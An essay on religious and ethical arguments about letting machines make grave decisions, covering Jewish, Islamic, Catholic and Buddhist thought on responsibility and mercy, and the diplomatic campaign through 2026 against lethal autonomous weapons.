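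The golem's silence was part of the case against it, and medieval commentators thought that intelligence and speech set human beings apart. Machines now talk fluently, and in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, Nevins wrote in 2023 that language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. In his responsum he distinguishes people from machines on other grounds, arguing that a machine cannot appreciate what an act means, accept or reject responsibility, or feel fear, pain or love. In a lecture that The JC reported, he added shame for one's own mistakes to this list.

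Buddhists focus on intention, as they do in the nuclear debate. Commentators on the early scriptures gave five conditions for an act of killing: a living being exists, the killer knows it is alive, intends to kill it and makes an effort, and it dies. A machine that intends nothing cannot meet the third condition, but the person who set it going can, because the commentators include fixed devices among the means of killing. The monastic code likewise treats a monk as a killer if he digs a pit for someone to die in and someone does.

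Buddhists have less reason than Catholics to think that a machine could never have intentions. In conversations with scientists published in 1992 as *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a computer might one day support a stream of consciousness. If one did, the Buddhist objection that machines lack intentions would no longer apply to it, though Buddhists might have other objections to letting it make decisions.

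Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases and get 80 wrong, and a machine would get 50 wrong. Anyone who insists on the officials is asking 30 more people to accept a wrong decision. Gains like this are realistic. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City bail decisions, in which judges choose which defendants to jail until trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40 percent fewer people with no more missed appearances.

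Whether this defeats the argument depends on what premise 2 claims. If it means that people with a conscience decide better, a machine that makes fewer errors refutes it. The Vatican partly relied on this reading in January 2025, when it wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", wording that leaves room for a future machine that can.

Premise 2 may instead mean that even a correct decision wrongs a person if whatever made it could not understand what it was doing. No error rate can refute that claim, but its defenders then have to explain to the 30 people why the decider's inner life matters more than their freedom or income.

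Counting errors also requires agreement on what an error is. Kleinberg and colleagues could check whether a defendant came to court. Nobody can check in the same way whether a widow deserved leniency, so the evidence that machines are more accurate is stronger for predictions than for the judgments that religious writers care about most.

Some religious thinkers accept that greater accuracy could justify letting machines make decisions. Nevins allows that if machines came to act with greater moral consistency than people, using them might be "arguably mandatory", though he still wants humans to supervise them. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham goes further in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*. He thinks resistance to AI often comes from fear of technology, and he sees no reason in principle not to rely on sufficiently expert software, even for rulings on Jewish law. He makes an exception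 for bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, whose rulings bind because of who issues them.

Other rabbis disagree. Brand, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?*, summarises a 2023 podcast in which four Orthodox rabbis doubted that AI could replace human judgment and experience in rulings. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* raises both kinds of objection to AI rulings in Islam. In its test, ChatGPT matched the scholars' rulings on only six of fourteen questions, and the paper also argues that such programs can never have a jurist's status. The test is weak evidence about today's models, but the argument about status would still apply if a model matched every ruling.

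It is now hard to argue that machines cannot produce sound moral judgments. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Newer models are much more capable. A high rating shows that people find advice persuasive, which is weaker than showing that the advice is right, but most of the evidence we have about human advisers is of the same kind.

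A defender of the conscience argument therefore has to say that sound judgments are not enough. Many people would not want a judge who feels nothing for anyone and has learned decency as other people learn chess, even if he always passed a fair sentence. They might fear what he would do in a case his rules did not cover, but testing could reduce that worry about reliability. They would still believe that a defendant should face someone who knows what punishment is like, and this belief has more to do with mercy than with getting the answer right.

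A person can also use her conscience in deciding to rely on a machine. A doctor who trusts a blood test over her own impression still exercises moral judgment, because she has judged that the patient is safer that way. The conscience argument is strongest as a reason for people with consciences to decide where machines may make decisions, what goals to give them and when to stop using them. It does not by itself show that a person must decide every case.

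### Somebody must answer for the decision

1. When a decision wrongs someone, a person must be able to give reasons for it, accept blame and put it right.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. If a machine makes the decision, there may be no person whom others can fairly blame.
4. Therefore nobody may hand over a grave decision unless a person remains answerable for it.

Under this milder conclusion, a machine may decide as long as a person is responsible for the decision. The Vatican asks for "accountability for the use of AI at each stage" of a decision and puts the final responsibility on human decision-makers.

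In Jewish law, a person's agent normally counts as the person. The Talmud derives this from the Passover lamb, which the Bible tells the whole community to slaughter although only one person holds the knife. The exception is wrongdoing, for which a human agent is guilty even when he acts on another's instructions. If Reuben tells Simon to steal an ox, Simon is liable for the theft because God's orders take precedence over Reuben's. Reuben is still morally to blame for leading him into it.

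The rabbis then considered agents that cannot refuse. In Jewish law a courtyard can acquire property for its owner when something lands in it, so they asked who is liable if the thing is stolen. Ravina, a Talmudic sage, held that the sender escapes liability only if the agent is bound by the law. Rav Sama held that the sender escapes it only if the agent was free to decline. A courtyard fails both tests, so its owner is liable. An ancient commentary on Exodus applies the same idea to grazing. If a man's flock eats a neighbour's crops, he must pay if he left it with a small child, but not if he left it with a competent adult.

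Nevins puts autonomous machines in the same class as the courtyard because they have no obligations and cannot refuse. Liability therefore stays with the person who sent them. He thinks whipping a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat.

That establishes that a person is liable, but it could be the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. Nevins discusses an article in which two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, compare a self-driving car to a pack donkey. The medieval authority Nahmanides had distinguished a ploughman, who controls his animal like a tool, from a donkey driver, whose animal walks of its own accord. Sprung and Malka conclude that passengers should not have to pay for freak accidents they could not have foreseen. Another rabbi, Aharon Lichtenstein, feared where such reasoning might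 lead. He pictured a brilliant thief who plans a perfect robbery through indirect means and owes nothing under the traditional rules. Nevins himself proposes sharing liability among the people who design, sell and use the machine.

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can know and control, but a machine that learns may act in ways neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. A person may then suffer a serious wrong for which nobody is to blame, because nobody was careless.

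Critics reply that such cases are rarer than they look. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people have many ways of holding one another responsible and can extend them to new technology. Someone who uses an unpredictable system for a grave decision can be blamed for choosing to use it. The Vatican likewise holds that people who use AI and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". This reply works well for an agency that buys an untested system to save money, but less well for a hospital that chose the safest system available, monitored it properly and still lost a patient through an error nobody could have predicted.

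Human institutions have responsibility gaps too. When forty officials each handle a small part of a disastrous policy, it may be hard to find one who deserves much blame. John Danaher, another philosopher, has argued that some gaps are welcome, since choosing which of two patients to treat can trouble a person for life and a machine could spare her that. A religious critic would answer that if nobody feels the weight of such choices, society will make them too easily. Both claims are about psychology, and neither side has much evidence.

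A more practical danger is that when a machine does harm, institutions will blame whoever is nearest. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Investigators also found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

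Law can largely settle who pays when a machine causes harm. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot, which had given a bereaved customer wrong advice about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, as the rabbis would have done with the courtyard. A new European directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of carelessness, for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawmakers can impose such liability because it does not require anyone to be at fault. For the same reason, it cannot supply the blame, apology or honest account of what went wrong that injured people often want. The answerability argument shows that someone must pay and explain, but it is less convincing as proof that someone must always be guilty.

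### The judge in Islamic law

In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Muslim jurists meeting in Doha ruled that developing and using AI is allowed by default, subject to six conditions that *Faith & Technology* describes. They had reviewed the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* from ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. Fifty-three ICESCO member countries had approved the charter that March.

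Islamic law sets stricter requirements for judges. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist, gave a standard list in which a judge must be an adult, sane, free, Muslim, just, learned, and able to see and hear. He also required the judge to be a man, though some jurists allowed women to hear certain cases. He did not need to add that the judge must be human, since every item presupposes it. The requirements rest on legal capacity. God holds people accountable once they have reason and maturity, so children and the insane are exempt, and a machine has no capacity at all.

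A saying of the Prophet Muhammad describes three kinds of judge. One who knows the truth and rules by it goes to paradise, while one who knows it and rules unjustly goes to hell, as does one who rules in ignorance. A machine can't be held accountable in this way, because it can't be rewarded or punished after death. The saying also applies to human judges who approve an algorithm's output without understanding it, since they are ruling in ignorance.

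Scholars in several Muslim countries therefore allow AI to assist a court but deny that it can be the judge. Masoudian, Kazemi and Arabshirazi examine the idea of a robot judge in light of Islamic jurisprudence in *AI Robot Judges and Judicial Decision-Making*. One Iranian proposal would require an accountable judge either to validate the software's recommendation or to give reasons for rejecting it. A weakness of this proposal is that a busy judge would find it easier to agree with the software, since only disagreement requires reasons.

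### The person judged has a claim to mercy and a hearing

1. Someone who faces a grave penalty or loss has a claim to a hearing from a decider who can understand them and is free to show mercy.
2. Understanding them includes grasping what the loss would mean to them, and showing mercy means freely choosing to impose less than the rule allows.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Therefore a machine should not have the last word.

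Pope Francis often made this argument. In his 2024 World Day of Peace message, he wrote that algorithms must not push aside compassion, mercy and forgiveness, or take away a person's chance to change. That June, he told G7 leaders about software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He said it predicts from categories of data, while human beings can always surprise us. The Vatican adds that no AI application can "genuinely experience empathy", even if its answers sound empathetic.

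The right to a hearing has old religious roots. The Talmud forbids a judge to listen to one side before the other arrives. According to Muslim tradition, the Prophet sent his cousin Ali to Yemen as a judge and told him not to decide for one party until he had heard the other. In 1723 an English judge, John Fortescue, ruled that Cambridge University should not have stripped the scholar Richard Bentley of his degrees without hearing him. He remarked that even God had called on Adam to defend himself before passing sentence.

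Human judges often fall short of this ideal. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger and colleagues examined more than 1,000 rulings on Israeli prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. Judges granted about 65 percent at the start of each session and almost none just before a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so hunger may explain little of the pattern. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88 percent chance of winning before one immigration judge and 5 percent before another in the same building.

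Francis's argument doesn't depend on judges usually being merciful. A patient likewise has a right to careful treatment even when the doctors are exhausted. But this defense is weaker when no merciful person is available to decide. If the choice is between an official who will not read a claimant's letter and a machine that will, the claimant may reasonably prefer the machine.

Machines can also sound kinder than people. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (2023), John Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public online forum. Health professionals who did not know which was which rated 45 percent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, against fewer than 5 percent of the doctors'. However, the raters were not the patients, and the doctors were forum volunteers, who write short replies. The Vatican would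 call the chatbot's empathy a simulation. That matters a great deal to someone who wants company in grief, but less to someone who needs the tax office to understand that she was in hospital.

A machine could do much of the work of a hearing, such as taking down a full account, asking follow-up questions at any hour and checking the answers against the file. Mercy is harder to automate, because if programmers write an exception for people who were in hospital, it becomes another rule, and the next hard case will be one that nobody foresaw. The Miami figures show the drawback of leaving mercy to a judge's discretion, since he can favor people he likes. A sensible arrangement might use machines to make ordinary decisions consistent and give a person the power to depart from them, just as courts apply the law and presidents can pardon.

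### Irreversible acts need time

1. Anyone who decides can be wrong.
2. If people can undo an act, they can correct the mistake afterwards. If they cannot, they must find it beforehand.
3. Finding it takes time for doubt, new evidence and appeal.
4. Machines can act faster than people can check.
5. Therefore nobody should let a machine carry out an irreversible act at its own speed.

The rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, a law code of about the year 200, built delay into trials for capital crimes. A court could acquit on the day of the trial but had to wait until the next day to convict. While the condemned man was being led to his execution, an official stood at the court's door with a cloth, and a horseman waited within sight of him. If anyone offered an argument in the man's favor, the official waved the cloth and the horseman rode to stop the execution. The condemned man could also return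 to court to argue his own case, even four or five times, if his arguments had substance. Jewish courts had lost the power to execute by then, so the code shows what the rabbis thought justice required rather than what courts did.

Islamic law similarly favors leniency when there is doubt. According to a saying that Muslims attribute to the Prophet, it is better for a ruler to err in pardoning than in punishing.

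Nevins cites a case from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought something was wrong and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. Nevins asks whether an automated system would have waited. But having people in charge doesn't guarantee patience. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes had only minutes to identify an aircraft approaching over the Persian Gulf. They believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing, and they shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Both cases fit the argument from time better than they fit a general preference for human judgment.

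Delay can also be fatal, since a car that has to brake for a child has no time to consult anyone. Nevins accepts this, and his rule is to consult a human in any life-or-death situation unless waiting would itself endanger life. The argument also permits some decisions by machines. A system that held every irreversible decision for a day and told the person affected how to object would satisfy all five steps without any human having decided the case. This is therefore the least religious of the four arguments and probably the easiest to write into a regulation.

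It is hard to decide what counts as irreversible. A benefits agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that resulted. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to estimate what people on benefits had earned and demand money back. The method was unlawful, and the government agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.7 billion in debts. A public inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

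### Two hundred refusals in a day

Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing 200 benefit claims and an official has an eight-hour day to sign the refusals. Working without a break, she has 2.4 minutes for each claim. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she could read fewer than 600 words of each file, with no time left to think about them.

If ten of the files worry her and she spends 20 minutes on each, she has 280 minutes left for the 190 that look routine, or about 88 seconds each. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, ten of that day's refusals will deny people money they are entitled to, and she will probably miss most of them.

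Her signature does little to satisfy the conscience argument, because she knows too little about each claimant to use her conscience. In effect, the algorithm has decided. Some traditions would blame her as well as her employer. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares doing wrong unknowingly to picking up a red-hot iron ball without realising it is hot, which burns worse than picking it up with care. He was probably thinking of people who do not know that an act is wrong, so the comparison fits an official who has stopped asking better than one who has had no chance to find out.

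The official's signature comes closest to meeting the demand for answerability, because it gives a claimant a named person to complain about. But it is hard to blame her fairly for errors she had no time to find. The manager who set the quota is more responsible but has signed nothing, so the official becomes a "crumple zone" who absorbs the blame. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators have said that token human involvement does not get around this right. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, but the official may have both and still lack the time to review the case properly.

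Jewish ritual law suggests a defence of having a person sign off on a machine's decision. A household can extend the distance its members may walk on the Sabbath by placing food at a certain spot. An elephant or a monkey may carry the food there if the sender watches it and a responsible person receives it. By analogy, it might be enough to have a responsible human at each end of an automated process. Nevins applies the rule to robots that fetch prayer books, but he does not extend it to grave decisions. For those, he wants people to supervise and authorise what the machine does, and people can hardly authorise something they have not had time to read.

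Her signature does not satisfy the mercy argument, because she never meets the claimants and 2.4 minutes is too short to hear from them. Whether the demand for time is met depends on what happens after she signs. If payments continue until an appeal is over, the refusal can still be reversed, but if they stop at once, a correction may come after the claimant has lost their home. In 1970 the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, but in 1976 it did not require one before disability benefits were cut off.

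The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payments for routine tests and did not deny anyone care.

At half an hour each, the 200 refusals would take the official 100 hours, or twelve and a half working days. An agency could find some of that time by letting the algorithm approve claims on its own and keeping its staff for the refusals, since a claimant who gets the money has little need for mercy or an appeal.

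## What have religious bodies achieved on autonomous weapons?

The religious objections to delegation apply most directly to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Most military drones do not qualify because an operator picks each target, but Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, does. It circles over an area until it detects radar, then dives on the transmitter. The Harpy attacks equipment, but opponents mostly fear weapons that pick out people, for instance with cameras and software that recognise a soldier.

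Religious bodies joined the opposition to autonomous weapons early, but there is still no treaty on these weapons. Governments have discussed limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN convention whose members failed to ban landmines in 1996.

### Who started the campaign

Scientists warned about autonomous weapons before any church did. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, warned newspaper readers about them in 2007, and two years later he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of pressure groups, launched in London in April 2013.

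PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, was one of the campaign's founders. It was formed when the Interchurch Peace Council, which had opposed American missiles in the 1980s, merged with the Dutch branch of Pax Christi. Most of the other founders were secular, and several, including Jody Williams, had campaigned against landmines. PAX argues mainly from law and military practice, so it now represents a faith only loosely. Its most openly religious contribution was an interfaith declaration it launched with Pax Christi International in 2014. The signers called robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life".

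In November 2013, six months before diplomats first met on the subject, the World Council of Churches asked governments to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It later published a campaign guide for churches. Daisaku Ikeda of Soka Gakkai also called for a treaty. By contrast, the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published a statement on AI in 2019 whose signers affirmed that AI could give civilians in war more protection. They wanted human "oversight or review" of lethal action, a much weaker demand than a ban, since a review can take place after an attack.

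As a full member of the convention, the Holy See could do more than sign statements. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi spoke for it at the first expert meeting in May 2014 and argued that people must take part in any decision over life and death. In 2018 his successor, Ivan Jurkovic, urged the members to prohibit the weapons before they became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). The members had similarly banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported that the Holy See had expressed disappointment at the lack of progress.

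In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He asked the leaders to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and eventually to ban their use, because "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". In their joint communiqué, the leaders encouraged responsible military use of AI but did not propose a ban. Two months after the summit, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero presented the pope's call to the experts in Geneva (Watkins 2024, *Holy See*).

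### Death by algorithm

In the month the campaign opened, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns submitted a report on these weapons to the UN Human Rights Council, which had appointed him special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert role. He asked each government to stop testing and deploying the weapons until countries had agreed on rules. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should have no power of life and death over people. He seems to have meant that only someone who can die understands what killing takes away.

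Heyns developed the argument in later articles. Software that looks for people to kill reduces a person to measurements, such as heat, shape and movement, that either fit the target description or do not. Nobody considers whether this particular death is necessary. A soldier might notice that an enemy is about to surrender, or be unable to bring himself to shoot. Heyns thought everyone under attack should have at least that hope. He also thought people who let machines kill on their behalf stop acting as moral agents. He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no amount of technical skill can justify it.

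Heyns's claim adds a concern for the victim to the arguments from conscience and answerability, which are about the person who decides to kill. On this view, an enemy soldier killed by a machine suffers a wrong that a rifleman would not have done to him, even if the killing is lawful and without error and a named officer accepts responsibility.

Heyns was the son of Johan Heyns, a prominent Dutch Reformed theologian, but he based his case on human rights law and African ideas of dignity, not on God. The Holy See reaches the same conclusion from the belief that God made each person in his image. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that Francis and Leo XIV have both argued that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. In *Machines must never decide over life and death* (2026), the theologian Nass stresses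 that a machine does not understand that dignity.

### Is a bomb any more respectful?

The most common reply to the dignity argument is that people already die in war without anyone considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a map square 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this reply in 2016. In 2019 the roboticist Amanda Sharkey, who is sympathetic to the campaign against autonomous weapons, concluded that these weapons violate dignity but that other weapons do too, so opponents should not rely on this argument alone.

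Defenders of the dignity argument answer that the officer who orders the shelling has at least judged that whoever is in that place at that moment may be killed, and a court can ask what he knew. An officer who sends a machine to hunt for people across a valley for six hours has made no such judgment about anyone it finds.

This difference is real, but it is one of degree. An officer who watches soldiers enter a trench and then releases a machine over that trench alone for five minutes has judged more about the victims than a gunner firing blindly at a village. The dignity argument therefore condemns some old weapons and permits some autonomous ones. Catholics can readily accept that it condemns old weapons, since in 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the bombing of whole cities. Anyone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons has a harder time accepting that it permits some.

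The other main reply is that precise machines might spare civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not kill out of fear or revenge. He points to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Russia makes a similar case. Its delegate saw "big advantages" in these weapons for reducing harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Russia's concern is hard to take at face value after its years of bombarding Ukrainian cities, but that does not make the argument wrong.

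Some defenders answer that armies can have much of the precision without the autonomy. Software could stop a soldier from firing at a school while a person still approved every shot, but this does not work everywhere. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so engineers have built drones that can follow a target alone for the last few hundred metres. Such a drone is not autonomous in the strict sense, because a person chose the target, but similar software could also choose the target. If an army's real alternative to an autonomous weapon is unguided shelling, a civilian nearby has good reason to prefer the autonomous weapon. Anyone who still rejects it on grounds of dignity must accept that more people may die so that no machine chooses whom to kill. Heyns accepted this in principle, but few campaigners discuss it.

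The Holy See now objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of ability as well as dignity. In a paper for the convention's November 2026 conference, it argued that telling fighters from civilians and judging proportionality take human virtues that no machine can replace, as InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports. The claim is weaker for telling fighters from civilians, because that is partly a matter of perception, and software keeps getting better at perception. But judging whether destroying a bridge is worth the deaths of eight civilians requires someone to decide how much each matters, and better perception does not help with that.

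The paper relied on the laws of war, not on the just war tradition. In the same week, Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Bulgaria that Pope Leo regards just war theory as outdated. The paper did not address that debate or question armed self-defence.

### The comparison with landmines

A landmine nearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody makes any further decision after laying it. At the UN in New York in October 2025, the Holy See (2025) deplored the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty, because innocent civilians can set mines off. It said the same concern applied to any weapon that operates without meaningful human control. In a June 2026 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warned that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know whom they will strike, or when or where.

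Autonomous weapons most resemble mines when they wait a long time over a wide area. But unlike a mine, a drone can compare images and must land or crash when its battery runs out. Its owner may also be able to call it back. A drone that recognised soldiers well enough would not be indiscriminate as mines are, but people could still object that nobody chose the victim. The comparison therefore supports a ban on crude autonomous weapons more strongly than a ban on sophisticated ones.

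The 1997 mine treaty also provides a legal precedent, since it bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-tank mines. Many governments now want to treat autonomous weapons similarly, by banning those that target people and regulating those that attack tanks, aircraft or missiles. However, the campaign against landmines could bring survivors such as Tun Channareth to meet diplomats, whereas people who survive an attack by an autonomous weapon may never learn that no human chose them as targets. Armies also value autonomous weapons far more than they valued mines.

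### Votes in New York and vetoes in Geneva

The convention's 128 members still decide by consensus, as in the landmine talks. In principle the Holy See can block a decision just as the United States can, but a veto is useful only to a government that wants to prevent something. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, but the Holy See has no vote there. Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

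| Year | In favour | Against | Governments voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Included Russia and the United States |

These resolutions had the support of most governments but did not open negotiations. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the 2025 text modest and was disappointed that it did not reflect what the majority wanted. The United States had voted in favour in the two earlier years, so its change of vote mattered more than the small fall in total support.

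Russia, the United States, India and Israel have been the most consistent opponents of a binding treaty. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how its people control the weapons. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few weapons an army would want to build.

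The Geneva experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 they agreed on elements for a possible instrument, including a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners objected that the text left out weapons designed to strike people. The dignity argument is about these weapons.

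### The appeals of 2026

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their October 2023 call for a treaty. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting people. They urged governments to open negotiations at the November conference.

On 30 October, Pope Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He asked for effective, informed and responsible human oversight of decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force. He also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people who suffered harm might have to confront "a faceless entity".

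The Holy See's paper was more specific than the pope's appeal. It proposed an immediate moratorium while governments negotiated a binding treaty. The treaty would ban systems that choose people as targets or may cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. The Holy See also repeated its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to supervise AI.

### What the November conference decided

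The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening talks on a binding protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented such talks. The United States favoured voluntary standards, and Russia raised procedural objections.

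Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, had wanted governments to commit to binding rules that year. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Members will not decide whether it should be binding until the group has finished drafting it.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate" and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risks, complaining that governments would be talking "for the 14th year".

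The critics are closer to the truth, though the new mandate goes a little further than the last one because it requires the experts to draft an instrument, not just elements of one. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. But if the United States or Russia still objects to binding rules in 2028, the consensus rule will again let either block a protocol. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did on landmines, or ask the General Assembly to open talks by vote, as it did on nuclear weapons. Either way, the main military powers would probably stay out.

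### Which ideas came from religious bodies?

Few of the important phrases in the debate began with religious bodies. Article 36, a small British pressure group, introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Holy See later adopted it. The elements that experts agreed on in September 2026 refer to human control and also to "human judgment", the term the American military has preferred since a 2012 Pentagon directive. The United States, which opposes a treaty, has therefore influenced the wording more clearly than any church has.

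In 2018 the Holy See asked for an outright prohibition on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning those that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulating all others. The Holy See's 2026 treaty proposal has almost the same structure, so the Red Cross probably influenced the Vatican on this point, though other governments had also moved to that position.

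The claim that a machine must never choose to kill a person is harder to trace. Heyns, the secular campaigners and the World Council of Churches were all making it in 2013. Guterres called such weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019. In October 2023, eight months before Francis spoke to the G7, Guterres and Spoljaric said that machines targeting people would cross a moral line. Francis gave the idea a short and memorable form, but it was already in use at the UN.

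Two proposals are more distinctively the Vatican's. One is the international organisation for AI, which the November decision did not create. The other is Leo's demand that AI be "disarmed", an image he draws from the church's nuclear campaigns. The demand attracted headlines, but governments did not include it in the mandate they agreed three weeks later.

Religious bodies have contributed most to the dignity argument. They kept raising it with diplomats when many delegations preferred to discuss whether the weapons could comply with existing law. Yet dignity is not on the list of agreed subjects that the experts' chairman gave in September. The list covers the laws of war, human control, risk and accountability, all of which military lawyers can discuss without settling what human dignity means.

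Six of the seven governments that proposed negotiations in November represent countries with large Catholic populations or a long Catholic history. This may reflect the church's influence, but none of the seven is a major military power, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had already worked together against nuclear weapons. Poland, which is more Catholic than most of them, had left the landmine treaty nine months before the conference.

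## What do religious bodies ask of AI companies and governments?

Most AI is not a weapon, and private companies build nearly all of it. Religious bodies that want limits on chatbots, hiring software or automated tutors therefore have to persuade companies, which answer to shareholders, as well as governments, which answer to voters. Vatican officials had been meeting Silicon Valley executives for about ten years when Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) compares it with Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change.

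### Power, pace and values in the encyclical

Leo signed the encyclical 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on factory workers and their employers. Leo XIII defended both private property and trade unions. The present pope objects to how much power companies hold over AI, not to their making it (paragraphs 5, 95 and 96). Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* quotes his rejection of the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". For example, when a company changes how its chatbot talks to teenagers about suicide, the change can reach users in dozens of countries overnight without a vote in any parliament.

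Two principles of Catholic social teaching explain the complaint. The first is the common good, which means the social conditions that let people flourish, individually and in groups. It differs from total benefit. Suppose a program adds $10 billion to a country's income but ruins the main employer in forty towns. An economist could count that as a gain because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. A Catholic applying the common good would ask whether people in those towns can still live decently.

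Subsidiarity means leaving each decision to the smallest body able to make it. By this principle, a school should decide how its pupils use a tutoring program, and neither a distant company nor a government should decide for it. But no school can test whether an AI model would help someone make nerve gas, so a national or international body has to do that.

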